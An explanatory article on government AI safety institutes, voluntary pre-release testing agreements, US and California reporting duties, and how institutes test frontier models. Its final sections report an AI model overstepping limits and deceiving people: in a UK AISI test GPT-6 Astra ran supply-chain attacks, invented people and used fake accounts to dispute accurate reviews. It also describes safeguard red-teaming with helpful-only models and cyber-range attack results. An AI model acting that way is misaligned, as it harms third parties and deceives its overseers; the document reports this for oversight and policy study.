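# AI safety institutes and the sharing of internal safety evaluations under pressure to deregulate AI

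## What are AI safety institutes, and what do they ask companies to share?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops methods for testing them, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. Britain founded the first in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and reports having over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. The American institute has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since June 2025 and is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. According to the AI Security Institute (2026), both belong to an international network with institutes in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore.

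Above all, the institutes want access to models before their public release, for what is called pre-deployment testing. Companies also frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026). Some requests extend to a company's defences. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic and OpenAI gave both institutes non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs.

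### Which models, and which tests

The institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Definitions of the frontier vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, includes any model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. California's disclosure law SB 53 instead defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them, which must exceed 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run (archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The US executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has a narrower category, the "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security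 Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities.

These lines may not match. A company can estimate how much computing power it will use before it trains a model, so California's rule is fairly easy to apply. But computing power is only a stand-in for what a model can do, and an efficiently trained model could be dangerous and still fall below the threshold.

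Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" broadly to mean any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or the organisation operating it. Safety evaluations of frontier models come in three kinds.

Dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether a model could do serious harm, or help somebody do it, if nothing prevented it. Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed, described four techniques. Automated question sets give a quick but shallow measure. In red-teaming, specialists spend time probing the model. Uplift studies compare what people can do with the model to what they can do with existing tools such as internet search. Agent evaluations let the model plan, browse the web and use other tools over many steps. Evaluators want safeguards turned off for dangerous-capability evaluations because they learn little about what a model can do when it refuses.

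Safeguard evaluations measure how hard it is to get past a model's protections: the training that makes it refuse some requests, the classifiers, and account monitoring. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give help it should withhold.

Alignment evaluations test for unwanted behaviour that no user requested, such as deceiving the model's operators, cheating on a task or exceeding its permissions. The AI Security Institute has published work on cheating during evaluations and on whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

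None of these results is enough on its own to judge a model's risk. A model with dangerous capabilities may be acceptable to release if its safeguards hold, but safeguards against misuse by outside users do little if the model itself misbehaves inside the company that built it. Companies therefore write safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which capabilities count as dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published framework.

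### Why the developer knows more

Internal safety evaluations are tests that a company runs on its own model, with knowledge no outsider has. The company holds the training data, every intermediate version of the model and the records of how its staff use it. For models used inside a company, Charnock and colleagues propose disclosing information that outsiders cannot see, such as the share of computing power that goes to these models, whether they work for minutes or days without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators cannot even find out independently which internal systems exist, let alone what they can do.

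Publishing test results only partly narrows the gap. Readers often can't tell exactly how the company ran a test or, as Brundage and colleagues point out, whether it softened or withheld bad findings. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, because a detailed description of a safeguard also helps people break it. But the company is judging its own product while competing to release it, and safety staff can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early.

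Developers don't know everything about their own systems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that a developer's openness can be only as useful as the information the developer has. Outside evaluators are numerous, independent and varied in background, and may find what the company never thought to look for.

### An institute measures, a regulator orders

Unlike regulators, institutes of the British or American type cannot demand documents, set conditions or punish those who disobey. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute described itself as "not a regulator" but "a secondary check". It did not aim to declare any system safe and took no responsibility for a company's decision to release one. It kept its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests, and planned to publish only selected results. CAISI was weaker in one respect, because it lacked permanent legal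 standing as of May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

Some critics think testing isn't enough without enforcement powers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wanted regulators to have powers to scrutinise models and possibly block releases, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. Currently, an institute that finds something alarming can tell the company and its own government, but can't force either to act.

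### Five routes out of the company

Companies share evaluation results through voluntary testing agreements, system cards, filings required by law, external audits or incident reports.

Under a voluntary testing agreement, a company mainly shares a model rather than documents, and the institute produces its own results. According to Tom's Hardware, all five leading American developers had such agreements with CAISI by May 2026. NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The institute and the company see the findings, and evaluators elsewhere in the US government may see them too. For Britain, a UK government factsheet adds national security partners and foreign counterparts to the list. The public sees only what the institute chooses to release. A company can refuse to take part in testing. It can also decline the separate offer in the June 2026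 order, which would give the federal government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

A system card, also called a model card, is a document that a company publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Whether a company must publish one depends on where it does business. SB 53 requires a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish, no later than launch, summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. (A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.) The developer can meet this requirement by including the summaries in a system card. It may black out passages to protect trade secrets or security, but according to AGORA's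 text of the law, it must describe and justify the cuts as far as those concerns permit and keep the full version for five years.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Only staff with a need to know may read the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. The state Attorney General enforces SB 53 through civil penalties, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The reporting duty covers only assessments a company has made, so a company that assesses little has little to report. Such a company must still follow its own published framework, which has to address internal use. New York's RAISE Act contains a similar reporting duty, according to *Internal Deployment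 Gaps in AI Regulation*.

In an external audit, an outside body checks whether a company's safety claims are true and its controls adequate. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which establishes whether a particular claim is true, from evaluation, and propose audits that combine the two with deep access to non-public information. The company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, would read the full report, while everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. In most cases, the company can refuse an audit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the weak promises in companies' frameworks: Anthropic's provides for external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI's "when available and feasible". Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance.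 Most outside evaluators have worked on a model through an interface, without seeing the systems around it. The first exception came in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

An incident report covers something that has already gone wrong. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From January 2027, the public gets an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. Developers cannot lawfully refuse to report, but the law defines these incidents narrowly. Three of the four types of incident require an injury, a death or a catastrophe.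 If an AI agent broke into another firm's servers and hurt nobody, the developer would normally have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

### One imagined release

Suppose a Californian company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It has a safety framework, as well as testing agreements with CAISI and UK AISI. The company and its calendar are fictitious.

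| Stage | What the company knows | What an institute might see | What the public reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 0: training ends | Data, computing power, scores of every intermediate version | Nothing, unless the company volunteers it | Nothing |
| Week 2: staff start using the model | Who uses it, for which tasks, how long it runs alone, what the monitors flag | Usually nothing; the state emergency office later receives a confidential summary of any risk assessment | Nothing |
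| Weeks 3–8: internal safety evaluations | Every result, including failed and repeated tests, and how near the model comes to the framework's thresholds | Perhaps a summary | Nothing |
| Weeks 6–8: institute testing | The institutes' feedback | The model through an interface, perhaps also a version without safeguards | Nothing |
| Week 10: decision to launch | The whole file, the objections of its staff, the commercial cost of waiting | Perhaps a repaired version to retest | Nothing |
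| Week 11: launch | All of the above | The system card, to set beside its own results | The system card, and possibly a short post by an institute |

For example, testers might find that the version without safeguards completes a simulated attack on a corporate network in three attempts out of ten. They might also need four hours to break the safeguards at first, and twenty after a repair. The system card might report only that the model has greater cyber capability and that the company strengthened its safeguards after outside testing. Both statements would be true, but a reader could not work out any of the test results from them.

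The institute's knowledge is also incomplete. It tested the week 6 model, so if the company retrained the model in week 9, outsiders may never have examined the version on sale. If the company had kept the model for its own use, which is called internal deployment, there would be no last row, because SB 53 ties the duty to publish to "deployment", which it defines as making a model available to a third party.

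### The disagreement

Advocates of outside checks want someone independent of the company to check safety claims that outsiders cannot otherwise test. Their opponents fear regulatory burden, meaning the money, staff time, delay and legal risk of complying with rules. The advocates acknowledge that this burden is real. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits cost more the more assurance they give, and that firms which volunteer may lose ground to firms which do not. Charnock and colleagues, writing on embedded assessments, list developers' worries as leaks of intellectual property, legal and reputational exposure, and the diversion of staff from other work.

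One fear is that voluntary testing will lead to licensing by stages. A voluntary test becomes customary, then customers expect it, then a law requires it, and finally a company needs permission to release software. The early steps are plausible. In *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the law firm Taft advised clients that taking part in the June 2026 scheme "may become an industry norm". Tech Policy Press reports that, before the order appeared, some officials had likened the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the American agency that must approve drugs before they are sold. Under the order's own terms, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing.

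The same official may badly want to find out before criminals do whether a new model can break into a hospital's network, and still not want the government to decide when software goes on sale. The Federal Register text rejects "overly burdensome regulation" in its first section and sets out a plan for early government access in its third. SB 53 made reporting mandatory for the largest developers, while its findings warn against burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

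## How were the institutes and the first reporting duties set up?

The first arrangements were voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which the White House announced on 21 July 2023. According to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023), the companies promised to have their systems tested before release by both their own staff and outside testers, and to share information with governments, civil society and one another. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, adds that they promised to publish "transparency reports" on their systems' capabilities and limitations.

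CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that an accompanying White House document limited these promises to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". That excluded every model already on sale and any new model that only matched its best rival. The companies would also write the reports themselves, and no government gained a right to examine an unreleased model.

### Britain's taskforce becomes an institute

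In April 2023 the British government created the AI Foundation Model Taskforce to build the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models. Ian Hogarth became its chair in June, and the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, according to Markson's *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’*. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced on 26 October that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute. He launched the institute on 2 November, the second day of an international summit at Bletchley Park.

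*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK government, 2023) gives the government's reasons for setting up the institute. Companies were running most evaluations of the most advanced models themselves, to no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Tests that bear on national security need secret knowledge, which only governments have. Ministers also thought they could not regulate the technology well until they understood it better. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee, adds that national security tests could have legal consequences for private firms that ran them.

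The new institute would test advanced systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. Its early tests would cover AI's effects on society (including bias and manipulation), dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and the risk of losing control of a model.

The Taskforce had started with £100 million. The government promised to maintain its 2024–25 funding level each year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. The Taskforce's researchers became the institute's first staff, with priority access to a publicly funded supercomputing programme, and Hogarth stayed on as chair.

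The American institute, founded at the same time, had much less money. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), in the text carried by DiscountMags, put British funding at around ten times the American budget, which would make the American budget roughly $13 million. The comparison is loose because Britain's £100 million was an initial investment, not a yearly budget.

### What did companies agree to at Bletchley?

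Well before the summit, about a month after the Taskforce began, Sunak persuaded the heads of leading AI companies to let it test their latest models before release, according to TIME. At Bletchley he complained that only the companies had tested new models until then. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he said that governments and companies had now reached a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing before release. The UK government went further in its official summary of the summit, stating that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models.

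The statement from the session on testing was much weaker. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests. Governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models before and after deployment, but only for models developed within their own countries, and most of the companies were American. No company committed in the statement to hand over a model, and the statement included no deadline or agreed response to a bad result.

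Companies had pledged to give the Taskforce priority access, but the institute's founding paper stated more plainly than the speeches that the government would "seek" the same for the institute. Britain therefore opened the institute without fully securing the access its main work depended on.

On 17 April 2024 Greg Clark, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee, asked a minister whether the institute had seen the models companies were about to release, "as was agreed at Bletchley Park". Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024) records that he also asked whether developers had made the requested changes. In May his committee said it was concerned by suggestions that some developers had not let the institute test models before release. According to Computer Weekly, the committee wanted the government to name the models the institute had tested,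 summarise the findings, and disclose any changes developers had made as a result.

Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta pressed the UK institute to explain how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk, according to *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, The Verge Today's summary of a Financial Times report. The summary also reported that the institute already had access to some unreleased models, including Google's Gemini Ultra, and that no policy stopped a company from releasing a model that testers thought risky.

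The evidence does not establish a general refusal, since the committee itself wrote "if true" and at least one major developer had given access to an unreleased model. In UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*, Clark said the summit had produced an agreement that developers would submit new models. That is a fair reading of what Sunak said, but not of the agreed text. Companies also had reason to want the terms settled, since an open-ended test just before a launch could delay it by weeks. Both complaints arose because nobody at Bletchley had written down what access meant. The problem hasn't gone away. In September 2026, Anthropic launched a model without first giving it to the British institute, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

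Some critics wanted more than better access. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued that the British approach was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems were safe, and called for more attention to the settings in which people use them. The government had never claimed to offer that assurance, but politicians who present testing as the answer to public worry encourage people to expect it.

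### An American institute, and a separate duty to report

President Biden added a legal duty to the voluntary promises when he signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming and to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to do much of this technical work.

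The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* described the American, British and Singaporean institutes as a response to the Collingridge dilemma. Governments know too little about a new technology's effects to act well, and by the time they know enough, it may have spread so widely that acting is hard. An institute that tests new models promptly might help governments learn about those effects sooner.

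The institute could not demand information from companies, so section 4.2 of the order gave that job to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary had 90 days to impose a reporting duty under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make sure American industry can supply the national defence.

The duty applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from data without human labels), with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses across many fields. The model also had to perform at a high level, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Examples included helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful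 cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. Models that met this definition were covered even if they had safeguards.

That definition is hard to apply before a model exists, so the order used computing power as an interim test. The duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure California later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³.

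Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about:

- their current and planned training, including how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to improve safety.

NIST's guidelines would define the relevant red-team tests. Until NIST issued them, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already conducted on four subjects: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. Companies that had run no such tests had no results to report. The order did not let the Secretary stop a release.

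Separately, owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for reporting a model, in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. Real training never reaches the theoretical maximum, so it would take longer. The government paired the two thresholds because it wanted to know about any cluster that could produce a reportable model in weeks.

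The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which already surveyed industries important to defence, took on the reporting work. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models.

### The rule proposed in September 2024

A single survey could not keep up with an industry that constantly trained new models, so BIS proposed a permanent reporting schedule on 11 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024) and gave the public a month to comment. The rule would have applied to any American company, or anyone in the United States, that exceeded the computing thresholds. "Company" included universities and research centres.

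| | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | Over 10²⁶ operations in training | Same |
| Mainly biological models | Over 10²³ operations | Separate survey |
| Computing clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second, in one data centre, with links above 100 gigabits per second | Over 10²⁰ operations per second, with links above 300 gigabits per second; no single-site condition |
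| Frequency | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter |
| Time to answer questions | Not stated | 30 days |
| Content | Training and its security; ownership and protection of weights; red-team results | The same, plus other information on safety, reliability or national security risks |

Each quarter a company would email BIS a notice of any qualifying training run or cluster, including those planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with detailed questions. The company would have 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to answer requests for clarification. After its qualifying activity ended, it would have to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report.

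A company that planned in April to begin a large training run in August, for example, would have had to report the run in its notice of 15 April, because that notice covered everything planned until 15 October. By early summer the government could know about a model that did not yet exist and how the company planned to protect it from theft. Test results would follow in a later quarter, once the model could be tested. The public would not see this information, because the Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing it unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm the national defence.

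BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It also said that the threshold for models was higher than the computing power behind all or virtually all models then in use, so the rule was aimed at the next generation. Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank. BIS had left itself room to change the thresholds as the technology advanced.

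The bureau said that the order "mandates" all four kinds of information in the table, but section 4.2 lists only three for model developers. The bureau added the broad final category, which under the proposal would have let officials ask about nearly anything that they connected with safety or national security.

### Was this a proper use of a defence law?

The legal basis was controversial before BIS proposed its rule. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, observed that the order grew out of worries about "societal harms" such as algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs, while section 4.2 drew its authority from a Cold War defence law. On this view, if a president can use a law written to keep the armed forces supplied to supervise general-purpose software, it is hard to see which industry the law would not cover. The administration should therefore have asked Congress for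 a new law.

In the notice that accompanied the rule, BIS replied first by citing the Act, which allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The Act's definition of national defence covers homeland security as well as military production. BIS then gave a defence reason for collecting each kind of information. It said officials needed to know which companies were building models to judge whether the defence industry would have enough models. They needed safety test results because an unreliable model in military equipment could kill people, and security details because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model the armed forces relied on. They needed to know about dangerous capabilities because hostile states or terrorists might use them.

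This is a good answer to objections about the basic power to request information. The bureau had long used the same Act for compulsory surveys of industry, and section 4.2 required companies to provide information without dictating how they built a model or when they released it. The complaint that Washington was regulating AI through a defence law would be stronger if the order had included those powers.

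The reply is less convincing on scope. The bureau says most of its surveys cover subjects such as employment, supply chains, finances and production. Quarterly questions with no end date about whether software can copy itself are quite different. Whether they fit the Act depends on whether a study of industry's ability to support defence can include the dangers its products create. The definition includes homeland security, which favours the government, but the rule's final category would have been hard to justify even on a generous reading. The argument lost its practical importance when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes, before the bureau had finalised its rule.

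### Seoul, the company agreements and the network

At a summit co-hosted by Britain and South Korea on 21 and 22 May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They came from a wider range of countries than the seven companies that had made promises at the White House. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China among the signatories. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

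The companies' central promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. As Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* explains, each framework had to set thresholds at which the company would consider a risk intolerable and describe how it would keep its models below them. The company also promised not to develop or deploy any model it could not keep below those thresholds. Signatories promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments as well, according to Nolan's (2025) *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, which covers a later dispute over whether Google had kept its word.

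The promise not to deploy went further than anything in the 2023 commitments, and further than Executive Order 14110, which did not bar deployment. But each company set its own thresholds, so it could keep the promise by defining "intolerable" so narrowly that its models never came close. Publishing the thresholds partly addressed this, because outsiders could at least compare them across companies.

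The American institute then secured written agreements for the kind of access that Britain had mostly obtained verbally. On 29 August 2024 NIST announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. Bletchley had left vague which companies would give which institutes access before launch. The agreements also provided for joint research on evaluating and reducing risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

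The two institutes had been working together since April, when they signed an agreement to make their testing compatible, and they later ran several joint exercises. Other governments were creating similar bodies. At Seoul, the European Union and the leaders of the ten countries represented in the Bletchley testing session agreed a declaration on cooperation, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of this declaration and first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members. Kenya had joined, but Germany and Italy, which had backed the declaration, had no separate seats.

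The network let its members compare tests and discuss risks, but it could not supply them with models. The British AI Safety Institute acknowledged shortly before the first meeting that this kind of international cooperation still needed contributions from the companies.

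## What happens when a government institute tests a model?

Each institute still has to get models from the companies through separate agreements. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

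NIST's announcement gives the main terms. As under the 2024 agreements, CAISI may test a model before and after its release, and it may now do so in classified settings. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. Classified settings allow tests that need secret knowledge, such as whether a model's advice about a nuclear weapon is correct. (The classified cyber test in the June 2026 order is a separate procedure.)

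The announcement doesn't specify how many days the testers get, which documents they can read, what happens after a bad result or who decides what to publish, though the agreements themselves may. Its closest reference to a consequence is the phrase "voluntary product improvements". On the same day, UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft covering dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience to AI, according to the list of posts on the AISI website.

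### What do the testers get to see?

At the shallowest level of access, testers use the same interface as a paying customer. This is the right way to test the product as sold, but it shows little about what the model could do without its safeguards.

The next level is a version with some safeguards removed. A "helpful-only" model, for instance, lacks some of the guardrails that make the public version refuse some requests. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, the classifiers that normally block hacking requests were off.

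Testers may also get the model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text it generates while working through a problem. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), UK AISI could read Astra's raw reasoning, which let the institute find that Astra had often considered which targets it was allowed to attack before attacking the wrong ones. A tester who saw only the actions could have concluded that Astra had misunderstood which targets were allowed.

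The deepest access covers internal documents and the separate parts of a safeguard system. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the company gave the British institute from May 2025 for tests of its protections against biological misuse:

- prototypes of safeguards it had not released
- helpful-only models
- its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
- the reasoning traces of the models that monitor users' conversations
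- the option of having individual protections switched off, including the system that bans suspicious accounts.

Access to information such as the monitor's reasoning saves testers a great deal of time. They can see why a request failed and adjust the next attempt, while an outsider knows only that something blocked it. Real attackers don't have this help, and OpenAI points out that some of the failures UK AISI found would have been much harder for them to find. A long list of flaws found this way is useful for deciding what to repair, but it doesn't mean that the public product is equally easy to break.

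### How long does a test take?

The safeguard work of 2025 ran from May until the release of GPT-5 in August, with roughly weekly meetings. Tests tied to a launch can be much shorter. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in models, had three days with GPT-6 Astra and had fast access with visible reasoning for only two of them. Apollo is a private evaluator, not a government institute, but it was testing the same model for the same launch.

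Short testing windows are becoming a bigger problem because the tests are getting longer. On UK AISI's hardest network simulation, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours. A tester with three days could do many runs at once, but would have little time to read the results, correct a mistake in the set-up and run everything again.

### Testing what a model can do

UK AISI's cyber tests are the best documented. The institute starts with capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden "flag". UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

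Each of those tasks tests one skill, whereas a real attack combines many. The institute therefore builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete, from first reconnaissance to full control. UK AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to finish it. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per attempt. A second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment.

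The newest range, Zero Energy, simulates a firm doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range's defences, which include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on each machine. The model must recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password, and the designers did not plant an attack route for it to find.

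| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
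| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The May figures come from the institute's post, which Shah (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The Zero Energy counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of its ten attempts in April. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18, which is more than half of the attack. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

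The improvement from three successes to six is limited evidence of greater ability, because two equally good models that each succeed a little under half the time would differ by three or more successes out of ten in about one comparison in four. The Cooling Tower result is some further evidence of improvement, since no model had finished that range before. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models on Zero Energy is too large to be luck.

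UK AISI could not say from the April result whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system, because The Last Ones had no active defenders and did not penalize a model for setting off alarms. Zero Energy was meant to be harder, and in most respects it was, but nobody was watching the network and responding to the intrusion. The testers had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well with their simulation. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside, although they still had no login details. Even a perfect score therefore doesn't show that these models could get into a well-guarded company from the internet.

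The scores may also understate the danger. UK AISI says a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could each improve the results. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the simulated network's security design, said the network may be more secure than many real ones. But he warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably breach any hardened organisation.

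The institute underestimated how quickly models would improve. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months building the test, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt, and its median run cost $168.

### Testing what a model does unasked

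An alignment test needs a different design, because the testers can't ask for the misbehaviour they are looking for. For GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI wrote a test based on real cases in which models had attacked open-source software projects. Astra had to solve a hacking challenge after earlier attempts had failed. Somebody seemed to have left the internet connected by accident, but nothing was connected, and other language models made up the response to every command. The institute wanted to see whether Astra would keep to its assigned target or try a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software the target relies on.

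Astra carried out such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented people to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

OpenAI's system card measures the behaviour differently. It reports 60 cases in 499 samples (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and 2 in 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Clearer instructions therefore cut the rate about thirtyfold. That should reassure people who write careful instructions, but it is less reassuring for a company whose customers run the model millions of times, often with careless ones.

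Astra often asked for permission before acting, which the two older models never did. The only reply was an automated message telling it to use its own judgement. Astra sometimes then went ahead, in some cases after noting in its reasoning that the message was automated. The institute also tested whether Astra would sabotage AI safety research inside a simulated AI company and found no instance of it.

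### Who hears the results, and who publishes them?

The company gets feedback, as planned in the American agreements of August 2024, and does not have to wait for a final report. During the 2025 safeguard work, UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack it again. In America, the TRAINS experts also send regular feedback.

The public gets much less information, and often hears from the company first. OpenAI summarized UK AISI's alignment findings in the system card it published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The institute published its own post on 28 September. For those 25 days, the public had only OpenAI's summary, which gave no figures for older models on the supply-chain test.

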